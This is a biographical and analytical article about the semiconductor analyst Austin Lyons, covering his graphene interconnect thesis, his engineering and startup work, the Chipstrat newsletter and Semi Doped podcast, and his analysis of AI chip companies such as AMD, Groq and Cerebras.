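# Austin Lyons: the career of the semiconductor analyst who writes Chipstrat

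## Graduate research and engineering jobs before the newsletter

Austin Lyons is an American electrical engineer who became a semiconductor industry analyst. Industry analysts study an industry's companies and technology and publish assessments of them, often while advising companies in it. Lyons writes Chipstrat, a newsletter on the publishing platform Substack, works as an analyst at the advisory firm Creative Strategies, and hosts the podcast Semi Doped with Vikram Sekar, who also writes a chip newsletter. Much of his work covers the hardware behind AI. Most AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that come mainly from Nvidia. An AI accelerator is any chip that speeds up the calculations of AI models, including a GPU. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. Lyons's graduate research was on interconnects, the wiring that carries signals within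 a chip, between chips or between machines.

Lyons earned his first degree, in electrical engineering, from Iowa State University in 2009, according to a profile the university published about three years later. While there, he worked as a research assistant for Arun Somani, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, and for the physicist Alan Goldman. He then went to graduate school at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In *Chiplets explained*, a podcast episode from the chip designer Arm, Lyons recalled that he went because he had enjoyed his undergraduate studies so much and was interested in graphene, then a candidate to succeed silicon. He had no particular career in mind and was "taking it year by year".

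Sources date Lyons's master's degree to either 2011 or 2012. Pop Lab's *People*, the membership page for the research group of his adviser, Eric Pop, lists his thesis under 2011, and the University of Illinois' *Illinois students develop plant water-monitoring device* (2013) gives the same year for the degree. The university's online repository received the thesis, *Properties of graphene nanoribbons obtained by chemical vapor deposition* (2012), in February 2012.

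Lyons also holds an MBA from the University of Iowa, which is separate from Iowa State. The year he received it is not public; *Creative Strategies Welcomes Austin Lyons to the Team* (Bajarin, 2025) and Arm both name the school without giving a date. Lyons told Arm that he took the degree after working as an engineer for a while, so it very likely came after early 2013, when he still had an engineering job.

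### Graphene ribbons as chip wiring

Copper lines connect the transistors on a chip. As the lines get narrower, copper's resistivity rises and the current it can carry falls. Jiang, Kang and colleagues described copper wiring as close to a dead end for this reason in *Intercalation Doped Multilayer-Graphene-Nanoribbons for Next-Generation Interconnects*. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, looked like a possible replacement. Georgia Tech announced that its researchers had measured graphene ribbons as narrow as 16 nanometres and found that they could carry about a thousand times as much current as copper and conduct heat better.

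Those ribbons came from exfoliated graphene, which researchers peel in flakes from a block of graphite. Peeling produces excellent crystals but is impractical for covering a factory wafer. Chemical vapor deposition (CVD), which grows a carbon film on hot metal from a gas, can cover large areas, but the film is a patchwork of small crystals whose boundaries can scatter the current. Lyons's thesis and the journal paper that followed examined whether ribbons cut from this cheaper film could match those made from peeled graphene.

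*Transport in Nanoribbon Interconnects Obtained from Graphene Grown by Chemical Vapor Deposition*, by Ashkan Behnam, Lyons and colleagues, appeared in *Nano Letters* in 2012. A note marks Behnam, then a postdoctoral researcher in Pop's group, and Lyons as equal contributors. It does not list their separate tasks, so nobody outside the group can tell which measurements Lyons made. Lyons had already co-written a 2011 *Nano Letters* paper, which the 2012 paper cites for the growth of graphene on copper. He was also first author of a 2011 conference abstract that presented some of the ribbon results early.

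To make the ribbons, the team grew graphene on copper foil, moved it onto a silicon wafer coated with 90 nanometres of silicon dioxide, and heated it to drive off water and residue. They then deposited titanium and gold contacts and, between each pair, a strip of aluminium 2 to 4 nanometres thick, which turned to aluminium oxide as soon as it was exposed to air. A short burst of oxygen plasma removed the graphene not covered by the strip or the contacts, leaving a ribbon as wide as the strip. Under the contacts, the graphene fanned out wider than the ribbon, which helped current flow in and out. The team left the oxide strip in place on one batch and removed it from another before measuring.

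Using Raman spectroscopy, a laser technique, they estimated that the defects in the original film were about 200 nanometres apart on average, which corresponds to defect-free patches of about 40,000 square nanometres. Each ribbon covered between 2,000 and 40,000 square nanometres, so most of them probably fitted inside a single crystal and contained no boundary. This is the central idea of the work, and the electrical measurements support it fairly well.

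The first of those measurements was mobility, which is how fast charge drifts through a material for a given electric field. Both the thesis and the paper report 100 to 500 cm²/V·s at room temperature. Ribbons from peeled graphene had shown 100 to 1,000, so the CVD ribbons fell within the same range. In larger devices, CVD graphene consistently has lower mobility than peeled graphene, as one would expect if crystal boundaries matter only when a device is big enough to contain them. Large CVD devices still had three to six times the mobility of the ribbons. Behnam and colleagues attributed that gap mainly to the ribbons' rough edges, which take up a bigger share of a narrow strip, but they could not rule out differences in surface impurities.

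Calculating the ribbon's mobility requires knowing how much charge the silicon underneath, acting as a control electrode, draws into it. For a wide sheet, this is a standard calculation with two parallel plates. When a ribbon is narrower than the oxide is thick, the field that curves round to its edges also draws in significant charge. At a width of 40 nanometres, this fringing field accounts for about 72% of the total capacitance, so leaving it out would underestimate the charge, and therefore overestimate the mobility, by a factor of more than three.

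### Heat and the breakdown test

For a wire, how much current it survives matters more. Behnam and colleagues tested 22 ribbons, 15 to 50 nanometres wide and 100 to 700 nanometres long, by raising the voltage across each one in air until it failed. The best reached a current density of about 2×10⁹ amperes per square centimetre, which the team reported as the highest for CVD graphene wiring at that scale.

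Heat set the limit. A current warms whatever resists it (Joule heating), and at roughly 600 °C graphene in air oxidises and the ribbon breaks. For a long ribbon the balance is simple. Each unit of length produces heat at the rate J²ρWt, where J is the current density, ρ the resistivity, W the width and t the thickness. It loses heat downward at the rate g(T − T₀), where g measures how easily heat escapes into the wafer, T is the ribbon's temperature and T₀ that of the room. Setting the two equal at the breakdown temperature gives the largest current density the ribbon can take:

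J = √[ g(T − T₀) / (ρWt) ]

In his thesis, Lyons found that the maximum current density varied with the square root of the ribbon's resistance. That relationship is characteristic of Joule heating, which he concluded was the main cause of the ribbons' breakdown. The 22 ribbons in the paper showed similar scaling, but with a good deal of scatter, which the team attributed partly to uncertainty about each ribbon's dimensions and contacts.

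The oxide matters in the formula because silicon dioxide conducts heat poorly. By the team's estimate, it accounted for 65% of the resistance to heat flowing out of a typical ribbon. The junction between graphene and oxide made up another 34%, and the silicon below added very little. Earlier experimenters had used about 300 nanometres of oxide, while Behnam and colleagues used 90. In their model of a ribbon 35 nanometres wide, the thinner layer cuts the total thermal resistance by about a quarter. Because current varies with the inverse square root of that resistance, the ribbon can carry some 17% more current, a useful gain but far from a full explanation of the current the ribbons carried. The ribbons were also short, not much longer than the 100 to 200 nanometres over which heat can travel along the graphene to the metal contacts, so the contacts helped to cool them.

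Current densities this large can be misleading because a ribbon has almost no cross-section. The thesis gives a more practical measure, current per width, with a maximum of about 3 milliamperes per micrometre. At that maximum, a ribbon 35 nanometres wide carries about 0.1 milliamperes. For the ribbons' average thickness of 0.42 nanometres, this is a current density of roughly 7×10⁸ amperes per square centimetre, and the paper's best result is nearly three times higher.

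The contacts remained a weak point. Their resistance was at least 500 ohms for a contact one micrometre wide and grows as the contact narrows, so at 35 nanometres it would be about 14,000 ohms. At 1.7 kelvin, close to absolute zero, a ribbon 52 nanometres long behaved as a single quantum dot, a small island that electrons enter one at a time. The island was about as long as the ribbon, so the graphene was evidently clean from end to end and the barriers lay where it met the metal. Behnam and colleagues named the contacts and the variation between ribbons as the problems to solve before chips could be wired this way. Jiang and colleagues later tried stacking several layers of graphene with other atoms between them.

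### Identifying the thesis author

The thesis is almost certainly by the same Austin Lyons, although his published biographies do not mention it by title. The name, university and degree match. Semi Doped's *Contributors* lists "nanoelectronics research" in his background, which fits but would also fit many other Illinois graduates. His interview with Arm is stronger evidence, because in it he describes studying in Iowa and Illinois, going to graduate school for graphene and starting a company with friends while he was there. Sekar and Lyons also titled a chapter of their 22 May 2026 episode of *Semi Doped* "Austin in the clean room: graphene and bunny suits" (a bunny suit is a coverall that keeps a worker's dust off the wafers).

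### Intel, startups and John Deere

By about 2012 Lyons had a full-time job at Intel in Austin, Texas, as Iowa State University reported at the time. Gauger's early 2013 article in the *Iowa State Daily*, *Plant Link kickstarted by Texan ISU transplants*, confirms that he moved to Texas for it. Bajarin's 2025 announcement gives his job title as hardware engineer. Little else is public, and his biographies omit the month he started, the year he left, and the chip or team he worked on. Creative Strategies credits him with "advancing chip development at Intel", which could mean anything from circuit design to testing.

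His startup work began before the Intel job and ran alongside it, although the biographies list Intel first. In September 2011 he and four other engineers from the University of Illinois formed Oso Technologies. One of them, Eduardo Torrealba, had a dying basil plant and couldn't find a suitable device on sale to tell him when to water it. The five built their own, called Plant Link. Two metal leads in the soil produced an electrical signal that varied with moisture, and a wireless sensor sent the reading through a base station on the owner's home router to Oso's website. An algorithm there compared the reading with the needs of that type of plant and messaged the owner if it was time to water. At the start of 2013 the company had information on about 300 types of plants.

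Lyons built the website in his spare time while working at Intel, and kept in touch with the others by video chat. University of Illinois Research Park called him "co-founder and web programmer of Oso" when the company opened a Kickstarter campaign on 4 January 2013. The campaign raised more than $96,000 against a target of $75,000. Raising money from investors had been harder. Lyons told Iowa State University that investors were sceptical of young engineers with little business experience, so the founders had brought in Tim Hoerr, a startup veteran, as chief financial officer. He also said the team made design choices by asking "what will the customers want and how much will they pay for it". This is an early sign of the interest in the business side of engineering that he later told Arm was his reason for taking an MBA.

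Creative Strategies, Arm and Semi Doped all say he wrote software for "venture-backed startups" but don't name them. Arm and Semi Doped specify full-stack development, which means programming both the pages a user sees and the servers and databases behind them. Oso fits the description, since Lyons wrote its web applications and the venture firm Serra Capital had invested in it. The names of the other companies, the dates he worked for them and the date he left Oso are not public. When Dodson visited Oso in March 2014, it had five full-time employees and was packing its first orders (*Oso Technologies prepping product for delivery*, 2014). Hoerr later told AgFunderNews that all the founders had eventually left, and that the investors were about to close the company when a design agency offered to take over its management. The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro later bought PlantLink, according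 to University of Illinois Research Park's *Oso Technologies*.

The public record has no dated entry for Lyons for most of the following decade. During that time he left Intel, worked at the unnamed startups and probably earned his MBA.

Lyons's next job of known length was at John Deere, where he spent two years as a product manager on the autonomous tractor team. Bajarin gave that length in February 2025, so if Lyons went straight from Deere to Creative Strategies, he started at Deere around the beginning of 2023.

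Deere's autonomy project was well under way by then. The company had shown a driverless version of its 8R tractor at the CES technology show in 2022, and SAE's *Deere advances in-field autonomy* (2022) describes a machine that steered by satellite positioning and used six pairs of stereo cameras to detect its surroundings. Software on such a tractor has to interpret camera images while the machine is moving, so inference happens in the field instead of in a data centre. On 27 February 2025, a little over three weeks after Bajarin's announcement, John Deere (2025) released a new camera and computing kit that lets owners convert certain existing 8R and 9R tractors to work the soil without a driver. Deere said it had been testing with customers for five years, which would cover all of Lyons's time there. Neither Deere nor SAE mentions him, and which parts of the system he managed is not public.

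## Founding Chipstrat and joining Creative Strategies

Lyons probably started Chipstrat in 2023 or early 2024, while he was a product manager at John Deere. Reletter's *Chipstrat*, a directory entry from late November 2026, dates the founding to "3 years ago", which could mean any time between late 2022 and the spring of 2024, depending on how Reletter rounds. Lyons told Arm that he "eventually" started the newsletter after becoming a product manager. The only such job in his biographies is the one at Deere, which he probably began around the start of 2023.

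Lyons told Arm that Chipstrat let him write about technology and business strategy together. He didn't describe the newsletter as a plan to change careers, but it led to a new job within about two years.

### The newsletter and its readers

Chipstrat's tagline places it "between SemiAnalysis and Stratechery", two much better-known publications. SemiAnalysis publishes detailed technical research on chips and the data centres that use them. Ben Thompson's Stratechery is about the strategy of technology companies, and it covers chips from that angle. One article in Stratechery's *Chips*, for example, explains Nvidia's decision to sell several chip architectures as a way to serve every need and keep every customer.

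The two are closer than the tagline implies. When Dylan Patel launched SemiAnalysis, he also promised, in *Coming soon*, to connect business with the chip industry. Lyons differs from both mainly in how much he explains. He opened one article by promising to "very gently discuss networking and GPUs", and he often spends several instalments building up a topic from the basics before he gets to the companies involved. The comparison may also be fairly recent, since in July 2025 *Recommended by Casey Flint* listed Chipstrat under a different description, "an interdisciplinary lens on semiconductors, AI, and business strategy". The Chip Letter, a newsletter on computer history, puts Chipstrat in similar company by recommending it directly after SemiAnalysis and Fabricated Knowledge, another chip newsletter.

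Free subscribers can read each article up to the paywall. A paid subscription costs $50 a month or $500 a year, according to Sidestack's June 2026 directory entry, *Chipstrat*. Paid subscribers get the full articles, the archive and the chance to ask Lyons to cover a topic. Chipstrat also accepts sponsors.

Sidestack listed Chipstrat as having more than 10,000 free subscribers and "100+" paid ones. In November, Reletter listed "hundreds" of paid subscribers and a rank of 19th in an unnamed Substack chart. Bajarin called the newsletter "popular" in February 2025 but gave no figure, so it is hard to tell how fast it grew.

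The paid subscriber figures are only ranges. Sidestack shows "100+" for all five newsletters that Chipstrat recommends, although their free readerships run from just over 10,000 to more than 27,000. Reletter also uses ranges. It lists *ChipPub*, another chip newsletter, as having "tens" of paid subscribers, and the next range up is presumably 100 to 999. At $500 each, that many subscribers would bring Lyons between $50,000 and almost $500,000 a year before fees and discounts, which could be a useful second income or a very good living.

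Reletter counted 174 issues of Chipstrat by late November 2026. Over three years, that averages 58 a year, or slightly more than one a week. If "3 years" really means nearly four, the average drops to about five issues every six weeks. Reletter now lists Chipstrat as appearing twice weekly. The five latest issues came out over 19 days, or one every four or five days, so Lyons had sped up but was not quite publishing twice a week. All five were for paying subscribers.

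### The move to Creative Strategies

Creative Strategies announced on 3 February 2025 that Lyons was joining as a senior analyst. He kept the Chipstrat name, and Bajarin wrote that the newsletter would be "a key part" of the firm's "public and private analysis". Lyons told Arm that joining the firm made analysis his full-time job. The announcement doesn't cover who now owns Chipstrat or how Lyons and the firm divide its income.

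An advisory firm of this kind publishes some of its research and sells the rest, along with its analysts' time, to companies in the industry. Bajarin described the work as advising clients on "strategic initiatives" and helping them prioritise their competitive advantage. On its website, the firm says that eight of the top ten Fortune 500 technology companies trust it.

Lyons told Arm that his favorite part of the job is talking to the companies at the forefront of AI, chips and robotics and learning where they think they are heading. He thinks his background helps in those meetings because many semiconductor executives trained as engineers and respect an analyst who can push back on the technology, while marketing staff like dealing with a former product manager. He also said that an engineer gets to know one company very well, while an analyst can compare many.

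The access also creates a conflict of interest. Lyons said that part of his job is to give companies his "2 cents" on "some narrative that they could improve". An analyst who helps a company present itself better and then writes about it for investors is partly judging his own advice. Because clients pay the firm, it also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with them. Such conflicts are common in the trade, and readers can allow for them if they know who the clients are. Bajarin's announcement doesn't name any clients or include a disclosure policy. Lyons's articles in 2025 covered Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Dell, all among the largest American technology companies, so the eight very likely include some of his subjects.

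Lyons still criticised big companies after taking the job. In August 2025, Lyons (2025) argued that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was "missing the AI infra moment" because it was short of GPUs and power and was growing slowly. He considered this especially serious for Amazon, which relies more on cloud profits than Microsoft or Google does. This is only modest evidence of independence, because it isn't public whether Amazon was a client.

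### DeepSeek and AMD

Creative Strategies posted 22 of Lyons's articles on its website between 3 February and 21 August 2025. The listed dates can be later than when he wrote the articles. For instance, three very different articles are all dated 21 August.

His first weeks at the firm coincided with the alarm over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheaply trained models had helped cut Nvidia's market value by about half a trillion dollars on 27 January. Lyons (2025) wrote a three-part series on the company's papers because he found most of the discussion either highly technical or superficial. He distinguished V3, the general model whose paper had panicked investors, from R1, the reasoning model, and started with R1 because he thought it could upend OpenAI's business. DeepSeek had released R1's weights for anyone to download, which made it harder for OpenAI to justify keeping its own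 reasoning models proprietary. In a separate article, he argued that the small models DeepSeek had distilled from R1 would bring AI to laptops and phones sooner than expected, with consequences for Microsoft, Qualcomm and Arm.

On 18 February he wrote about AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, which sells its AI accelerators under the name Instinct. AMD had forecast that the market for AI accelerators would grow by 60% a year. Lyons (2025), in *AMD's AI Accelerator Business*, called the forecast "something of a double-edged sword". It gave investors confidence in the market but also led them to expect Instinct sales to grow at a similar rate. AMD had then stopped reporting Instinct revenue separately. Lyons took this as a sign that the company didn't want to be held to 60%, and he noted that it had made analysts and investors wonder whether Instinct was falling short. He asked whether 60%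 was too ambitious and whether to be optimistic about Instinct.

Around the same time, a report from his own employer, Creative Strategies' *AMD Q424 Earnings*, gave a much lower figure for the accelerator market's growth, about 26% a year.

A supplier grows at the same rate as its market only if its share stays constant. AMD's small share left it room to grow much faster than the market, but AMD could also shrink while the market boomed. Lyons reasonably described what investors would infer from the forecast, but that inference is a weaker guide to how Instinct would actually perform.

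AMD later gave separate forecasts for its own growth and the market's. In November 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that data centre AI revenue would grow by more than 80% a year over the next three to five years. The Next Platform (2025) reported her forecast and estimated Instinct sales for 2025 at about $6.2 billion. In July 2026, AMD (2026) put the accelerator market at about $200 billion in 2025 and $1.4 trillion in 2030, which is growth of more than 45% a year. On those figures, Instinct had about 3% of the market in 2025. If its sales grew by 80% a year, they would reach about $117 billion in 2030, or about 8% of the market. AMD was therefore promising to gain share, which is a harder target than the one Lyons thought it was trying to avoid.

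### Networking and Intel

In March 2025 Lyons began a series on how GPUs communicate, starting with how long it would take to train a large language model on a single GPU that performs about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second (Lyons, 2025). A training run of, say, 10²⁵ operations would take about 160 years. Ten thousand such GPUs could in principle finish it in under six days, but only if they all ran at full speed and never had to wait for one another's results. Real clusters are slower, partly because of the network between the GPUs.

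The subject also mattered commercially. Just over a week later Lyons wrote "Jensen, We're With You. But We're Not There Yet," about a question-and-answer session for financial analysts at Nvidia's annual conference. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, stressed there that the company built networking and switches as well as chips. He sounded frustrated to Lyons that this message wasn't getting through.

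About two months after joining Creative Strategies, Lyons attended Intel Vision, a company conference in Las Vegas that he called his "inaugural event as an analyst". He watched Lip-Bu Tan's first public appearance as Intel's chief executive and met executives in person, the sort of access that came with his new job. Lyons had previously worked at Intel as an engineer. He described the trip at the start of the second part of the networking series, dated 10 April.

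Tan's message at the conference was partly an apology. According to Futurum Group's *Can Lip-Bu Tan's Engineering-First Vision Get Intel Back on Track?*, he acknowledged Intel's setbacks and promised to win back customers' trust by delivering on its plans and changing its culture. Intel's own account, *Vision Keynote*, describes a new direction based on "collaboration, humility and a relentless customer focus".

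Lyons reached a similar view a few weeks later. Intel was trying to build up its foundry business, which manufactures chips that other companies design, and on 29 April it held a foundry event in San Jose. Intel's *Press Kit* (2025) put attendance at more than 1,000 customers and partners. In *Intel Foundry: A Cultural Reboot*, dated 2 May, Lyons (2025) wrote that the company was dropping its "old top-down, Intel-knows-best approach". He saw humility, admission of past mistakes and real engagement with customers, and credited new leaders who had worked outside Intel for the change. But he thought 18A, Intel's newest manufacturing process, remained a challenge.

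Hutcheson (2025), another analyst at the event, also thought the change was real. In *The Chip Insider®–Intel Direct Connect 2025*, he wrote that Intel had gone from knowing what a foundry is to understanding how to be one. He agreed that replacing insiders with outsiders was a big change, but thought it would have meant nothing if Intel had not also dropped the strategy of its previous chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, which still reflected the company's history of manufacturing its own designs.

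The two analysts' agreement lends Lyons's article some support, but both were judging Intel largely by an event it had staged, and Intel had already been using the word "humility" about itself. The conference was good evidence of how Intel wanted customers to see it. Large orders from outside customers, which depended heavily on 18A, would be a better test of whether the company had changed.

### Chiplets

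Lyons's longest run of connected articles in 2025 is about chiplets, small dies that a manufacturer packages together so that they work as one larger chip. He had meant to write a single explainer in May while travelling to a conference, but he became absorbed in the background and first published a history of how the industry shrank transistors and fitted more of them on a chip. The explainer followed on 2 June, and two more chiplet articles are dated 21 August.

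He began with the system-on-chip, a single die that holds processors, memory, input/output circuits and more. The larger a die is, the more likely it is to contain a manufacturing defect. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only 45% of dies measuring 8 square centimetres would work, against 90% of dies measuring 1 square centimetre. A company that builds the large chip from eight small dies can test each die first and discard the bad ones, so it wastes far less silicon. It does have to pay for the extra packaging and testing.

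Lyons gave two more reasons in his later interview with Arm. AI models need so much computing power and memory that designers now want chips larger than a manufacturing machine can print in one piece. Also, logic circuits keep improving as transistors shrink, but memory, input/output and analog circuits gain much less from newer, costlier manufacturing processes, so it makes sense to build them on an older one. Separate dies also let a company redesign its AI processor every year while keeping the same input/output die for two or three.

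His main example was AMD, whose MI300X accelerator combines eight GPU chiplets. For the MI300A, which is meant for scientific computing, AMD used six and filled the remaining space with the same kind of CPU chiplets it uses in its servers. AMD could therefore make two products largely from the same parts. Lyons thought a large company had to adopt chiplets first, because a startup selling a single chiplet would have found no customer with the tools to connect it to other chips.

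Creating an open market in which companies buy chiplets from one another is harder. In August Lyons argued that Arm's products could serve as a framework for such a market, and he explained the technical layers more fully in the interview. The lowest layer is UCIe, an industry standard for how signals and data pass between dies. Above it, an Arm protocol called AMBA CHI C2C keeps the dies' view of memory consistent, so that software can treat them as one chip. The top layer, Arm's Chiplet System Architecture, sets out how to divide a system into chiplets. Companies have to agree on that division before they can design parts separately. Arm also sells pre-tested processor subsystems and runs a partner programme, Arm Total Design, for companies that need help with the rest of the design and its manufacture.

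The interviewer, Brian Fuller, raised an objection from Geoff Tate, the founding chief executive of the chip company Rambus, that chiplets are still a technology for big companies. Lyons replied that startups had tried and failed because the standards and partners didn't exist, and that Arm was now "putting into place the things that are needed". Fuller is Arm's editor-in-chief and the podcast is Arm's own, so Lyons was assessing Arm's strategy in a friendly setting. Neither Arm nor Bajarin says whether Arm was a client of Creative Strategies.

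Lyons was cautious about the market, however, telling Fuller that "we really aren't there yet" and warning that chiplets don't make design simple. Engineers still have to deal with heat, power and electrical noise, but now across several dies, some of which may come from a supplier that has to share its data. The savings also come slowly, as a company reuses a chiplet across generations. His test for the next two years was whether any company would ship a system with chiplets from several suppliers, and then a second version that needed much less custom work than the first.

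## The Semi Doped podcast and his analysis in 2026

On 5 January 2026, Lyons and Vikram Sekar released the first episode of Semi Doped. Sekar writes Vik's Newsletter and on air calls himself "such a technology-minded person". By 12 November, Sekar and Lyons (2026) had released 59 episodes, about four every three weeks.

Semi Doped mixes technical explainers, earnings reviews and interviews with executives. An episode in one format often leads to one in another. On 19 January, for example, Sekar and Lyons (2026) explained how LiDAR (the laser range-finding used in driverless vehicles) works and who sells it. Three days later they released an interview with the chief executive of Innoviz, a LiDAR maker, who thought his competitors were already out of contention. In February they discussed seven suppliers of optical parts in an episode titled "What would you buy?", with a warning that it was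 not investment advice.

The hosts often conduct interviews separately. Lyons interviewed the chip startup MatX and Gimlet Labs, which runs AI models across chips from different makers, while Sekar interviewed the storage company WEKA. By May they had also started a free weekday newsletter with short comments on the news. Lyons described it as "the morning brew for semis".

Crusoe, which rents out AI computing, and Meter, which builds and runs data centre networks, sponsored the November episodes. Both do business in the AI construction boom that the hosts assess, and one Crusoe advertisement describes Lyons questioning the company's product team about data privacy. Guests often come from companies the show covers, including Microsoft, Meta and Intel. In March Lyons moderated a panel at a conference run by Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. A Synopsys executive later appeared on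 the show.

Intel is a small test case for whether such access softens the coverage. On 28 October Lyons interviewed Ravi Mahajan of Intel Foundry about EMIB, Intel's method of joining chiplets with small silicon bridges instead of a full-sized sheet of silicon. Twelve days later the hosts spent almost an hour on Intel's worst day on the stock market in 55 years. They attributed its poor outlook to a weak PC market, a shortage of packaging material and a factory accident in Israel that had disrupted chiplet supply, and debated how much bad planning was to blame. Interviewing an Intel engineer evidently didn't stop them from criticising the company, although a fall of nearly 30% had made criticism easy.

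### Groq and the future of GPUs

The first episode was about Groq, a startup that had designed a chip called the language processing unit (LPU). An LPU keeps a model's weights in static random-access memory (SRAM), which consists of transistors on the processor die. SRAM is very fast but needs six transistors for each bit, so it takes up a lot of silicon. GPUs keep most of a model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of denser memory chips beside the processor. Nvidia had taken on Groq's staff and technology without a conventional acquisition, and some commentators concluded that GPUs and HBM were obsolete.

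In the episode *Nvidia "Acquires" Groq*, Sekar and Lyons argued that LPUs were suited to very fast, predictable inference on small models, and that the largest models would still need HBM. The episode has no transcript to show which host made which point.

The arithmetic supports their argument. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a chip has to read all of it to produce each token (a word or part of one). A GPU that reads 8 terabytes a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's B200, needs 17.5 milliseconds per pass. That limits a single user to about 57 tokens a second, although many users can share each pass. Keeping the model in SRAM removes most of that delay. But Groq's original chip had only 230 megabytes of SRAM, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, so holding the same model would take more than 600 chips.

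Nvidia announced its own plans at its GTC conference on 16 March, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of Jensen Huang's keynote. The company paired a rack of Groq chips, called LPX, with a rack of its newest GPUs. Jon Peddie Research reported that Huang conceded that large models still need a lot of memory and said "we're just going to add a whole bunch of Groq chips". Nvidia claimed that the pairing increases token output by up to 35 times.

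The division of labour follows from how a model produces text. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* describes two steps that alternate through the model's layers. In the attention step, the chip reads stored data about the conversation so far, which grows with every token. In the feed-forward step, it reads weights, whose size is fixed. Glenn Lockwood lists two jobs that Nvidia gave the LPUs:

- They run the feed-forward step in mixture-of-experts models, which divide those weights into many separate "experts". Each LPU can hold a few experts in its SRAM.
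- They run a small draft model that guesses the next several tokens, which the large model then checks together. This is called speculative decoding.

The hosts were right that GPUs and HBM would remain in use and that Nvidia was adding to its range of inference hardware instead of replacing it. Their description of LPUs as chips for small models turned out to be too narrow. It fits the draft model, but LPUs also handle feed-forward computation, a central part of running very large models, as long as GPUs work alongside them.

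### Cerebras and the KV cache

Cerebras takes SRAM much further. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into separate chips, but Cerebras keeps a large square of it as a single chip. In *Cerebras IPO*, which the hosts recorded on 14 May as the company went public, Lyons explained why defects don't ruin such a chip. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of about 460 square centimetres would have about 46 defects, and the chance of a perfect one would be almost zero. But Cerebras divides the wafer into nearly a million tiny cores, so each defect disables very little. The wiring goes around the dead cores, and about 900,000 remain in use.

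Lyons said that roughly half the transistors are used for memory. That is correct, because 44 gigabytes of SRAM at six transistors per bit requires about 2.1 trillion of the wafer's 4 trillion transistors. The memory delivers 21 petabytes per second by Sekar's figures, more than 2,000 times the rate of the GPU above.

The difficulty is memory capacity. While a model answers, it keeps numbers called keys and values for every token in the conversation in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. On 26 January, in *Can Pre-GPT AI Accelerators Handle Long Context Workloads?*, Sekar and Lyons asked where Cerebras would put the cache of a long conversation. Their example was Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, running on four wafers. The wafers hold 176 gigabytes in total and the model's weights take 140, which leaves 36.

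How far 36 gigabytes goes depends on the model's design. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values that are 128 numbers long. At two bytes a number, each token adds

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

to the cache, or about a third of a megabyte. The spare memory would therefore hold about 110,000 tokens, to be shared among everyone using the system. One conversation at the model's full length of 131,072 tokens would need 43 gigabytes and would not fit. Storing the numbers less precisely helps. At half a byte per parameter, the weights shrink to 35 gigabytes and fit on a single wafer, with 9 to spare. Frontier models, however, are much larger than this one.

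The obvious remedy is to add wafers, and in May Sekar described three ways to divide the work among them: giving each wafer different layers, different pieces of each matrix or different experts. All three give up some of the speed that justified the design, because data leaves a wafer only at its edge, far more slowly than it moves within one. Lyons brought up proposals to attach a second wafer of memory, but saw a practical problem because power and cooling already come in through the first wafer's faces.

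MatX combines SRAM and HBM, and Lyons recalled its chief executive, Reiner Pope, discussing a design with weights in SRAM and the cache in HBM. In his April interview with Sekar and Lyons, Pope added that finishing requests faster also saves memory. By Little's law, the average number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each takes. If 100 requests arrive each second and each takes ten seconds, memory has to hold 1,000 caches at once. If each takes two seconds, it holds only 200, so each cache can be five times as long in the same amount of memory.

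The startup d-Matrix relied on SRAM for its first digital product, but its next chip, Raptor, will stack the processor on a die of denser DRAM. Sudeep Bhoja, the company's chief technology officer, told Sekar in November that this gives 16 times the capacity at a similar speed, and that a full rack will hold 2.3 terabytes. If so, a rack would have more than 2 terabytes left for caches after loading the 70-billion-parameter model.

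Caches can also move to storage. Nvidia's BlueField-4 STX, which Counterpoint Research (2026) listed among the main announcements at GTC, holds them for long conversations. WEKA moves them to flash drives and, in *Inference Is Eating Memory, and Tokens Now Run AI Economics*, advertises savings of 90%. OpenAI, Cerebras's most important customer, works around the limit by using different hardware for different jobs. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, it runs the fast Codex Spark coding model on Cerebras and the fuller Codex 5.3 on GPUs.

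In January the hosts suggested that chips designed before large language models might become more like GPUs as they added memory. Raptor and Nvidia's pairing of LPUs with GPUs both support that idea. It was still unclear in May whether Cerebras would follow, and Lyons named long contexts and KV caching among the problems for a future wafer.

Investors were more enthusiastic about Cerebras than this analysis would suggest. The company raised about $5.5 billion at $185 a share, and the price then rose by nearly 70%. Lyons admitted that day that he had been "bearish" on both Groq and Cerebras because their designers couldn't have known what language models would need. He now thought the two had survived long enough to be in the "right place at the right time", with fast chips on sale while newer rivals still had little to sell. SemiAnalysis changed its mind at about the same time. It had considered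 the wafer's technical weaknesses too serious until six months earlier, but then customers began paying extra for fast tokens.

The hosts differed over how big that demand would become. Sekar thought most people could wait a minute for an answer. Lyons pointed to AI agents, which carry out many steps in a row, so delays add up. Ten steps take 100 seconds if each takes ten seconds, but only ten seconds if each takes one. He also worried that Cerebras's suppliers could not expand quickly, because many of the parts are made only for its wafers. Sekar replied that the whole AI supply chain had the same problem. Lyons agreed, but noted that other suppliers already make their components in huge numbers.

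### Custom chips

In November Lyons turned to custom ASICs, or XPUs, which are AI accelerators designed for one large customer. His Chipstrat series on them began on 13 November with an article on Qualcomm, in which he wrote, "I'm bullish on XPUs." An article on Intel followed within days and one on AMD about a week later, according to Reletter's listing.

Two of his podcast subjects earlier in the year help explain the optimism. In January, Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe told the show that the company had designed its Maia 200 chip only for inference, and claimed about 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. At that rate, the same work costs about 23% less. If designing a chip cost $500 million, Microsoft would recover the money after replacing about $2.2 billion of other hardware. A cloud giant can easily spend that much, but most companies can't. In March,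 Lyons described in detail Meta's MTIA accelerators, which use chiplets so that Meta can produce four generations in two years. He had told Arm that chiplets would allow this kind of rapid redesign.

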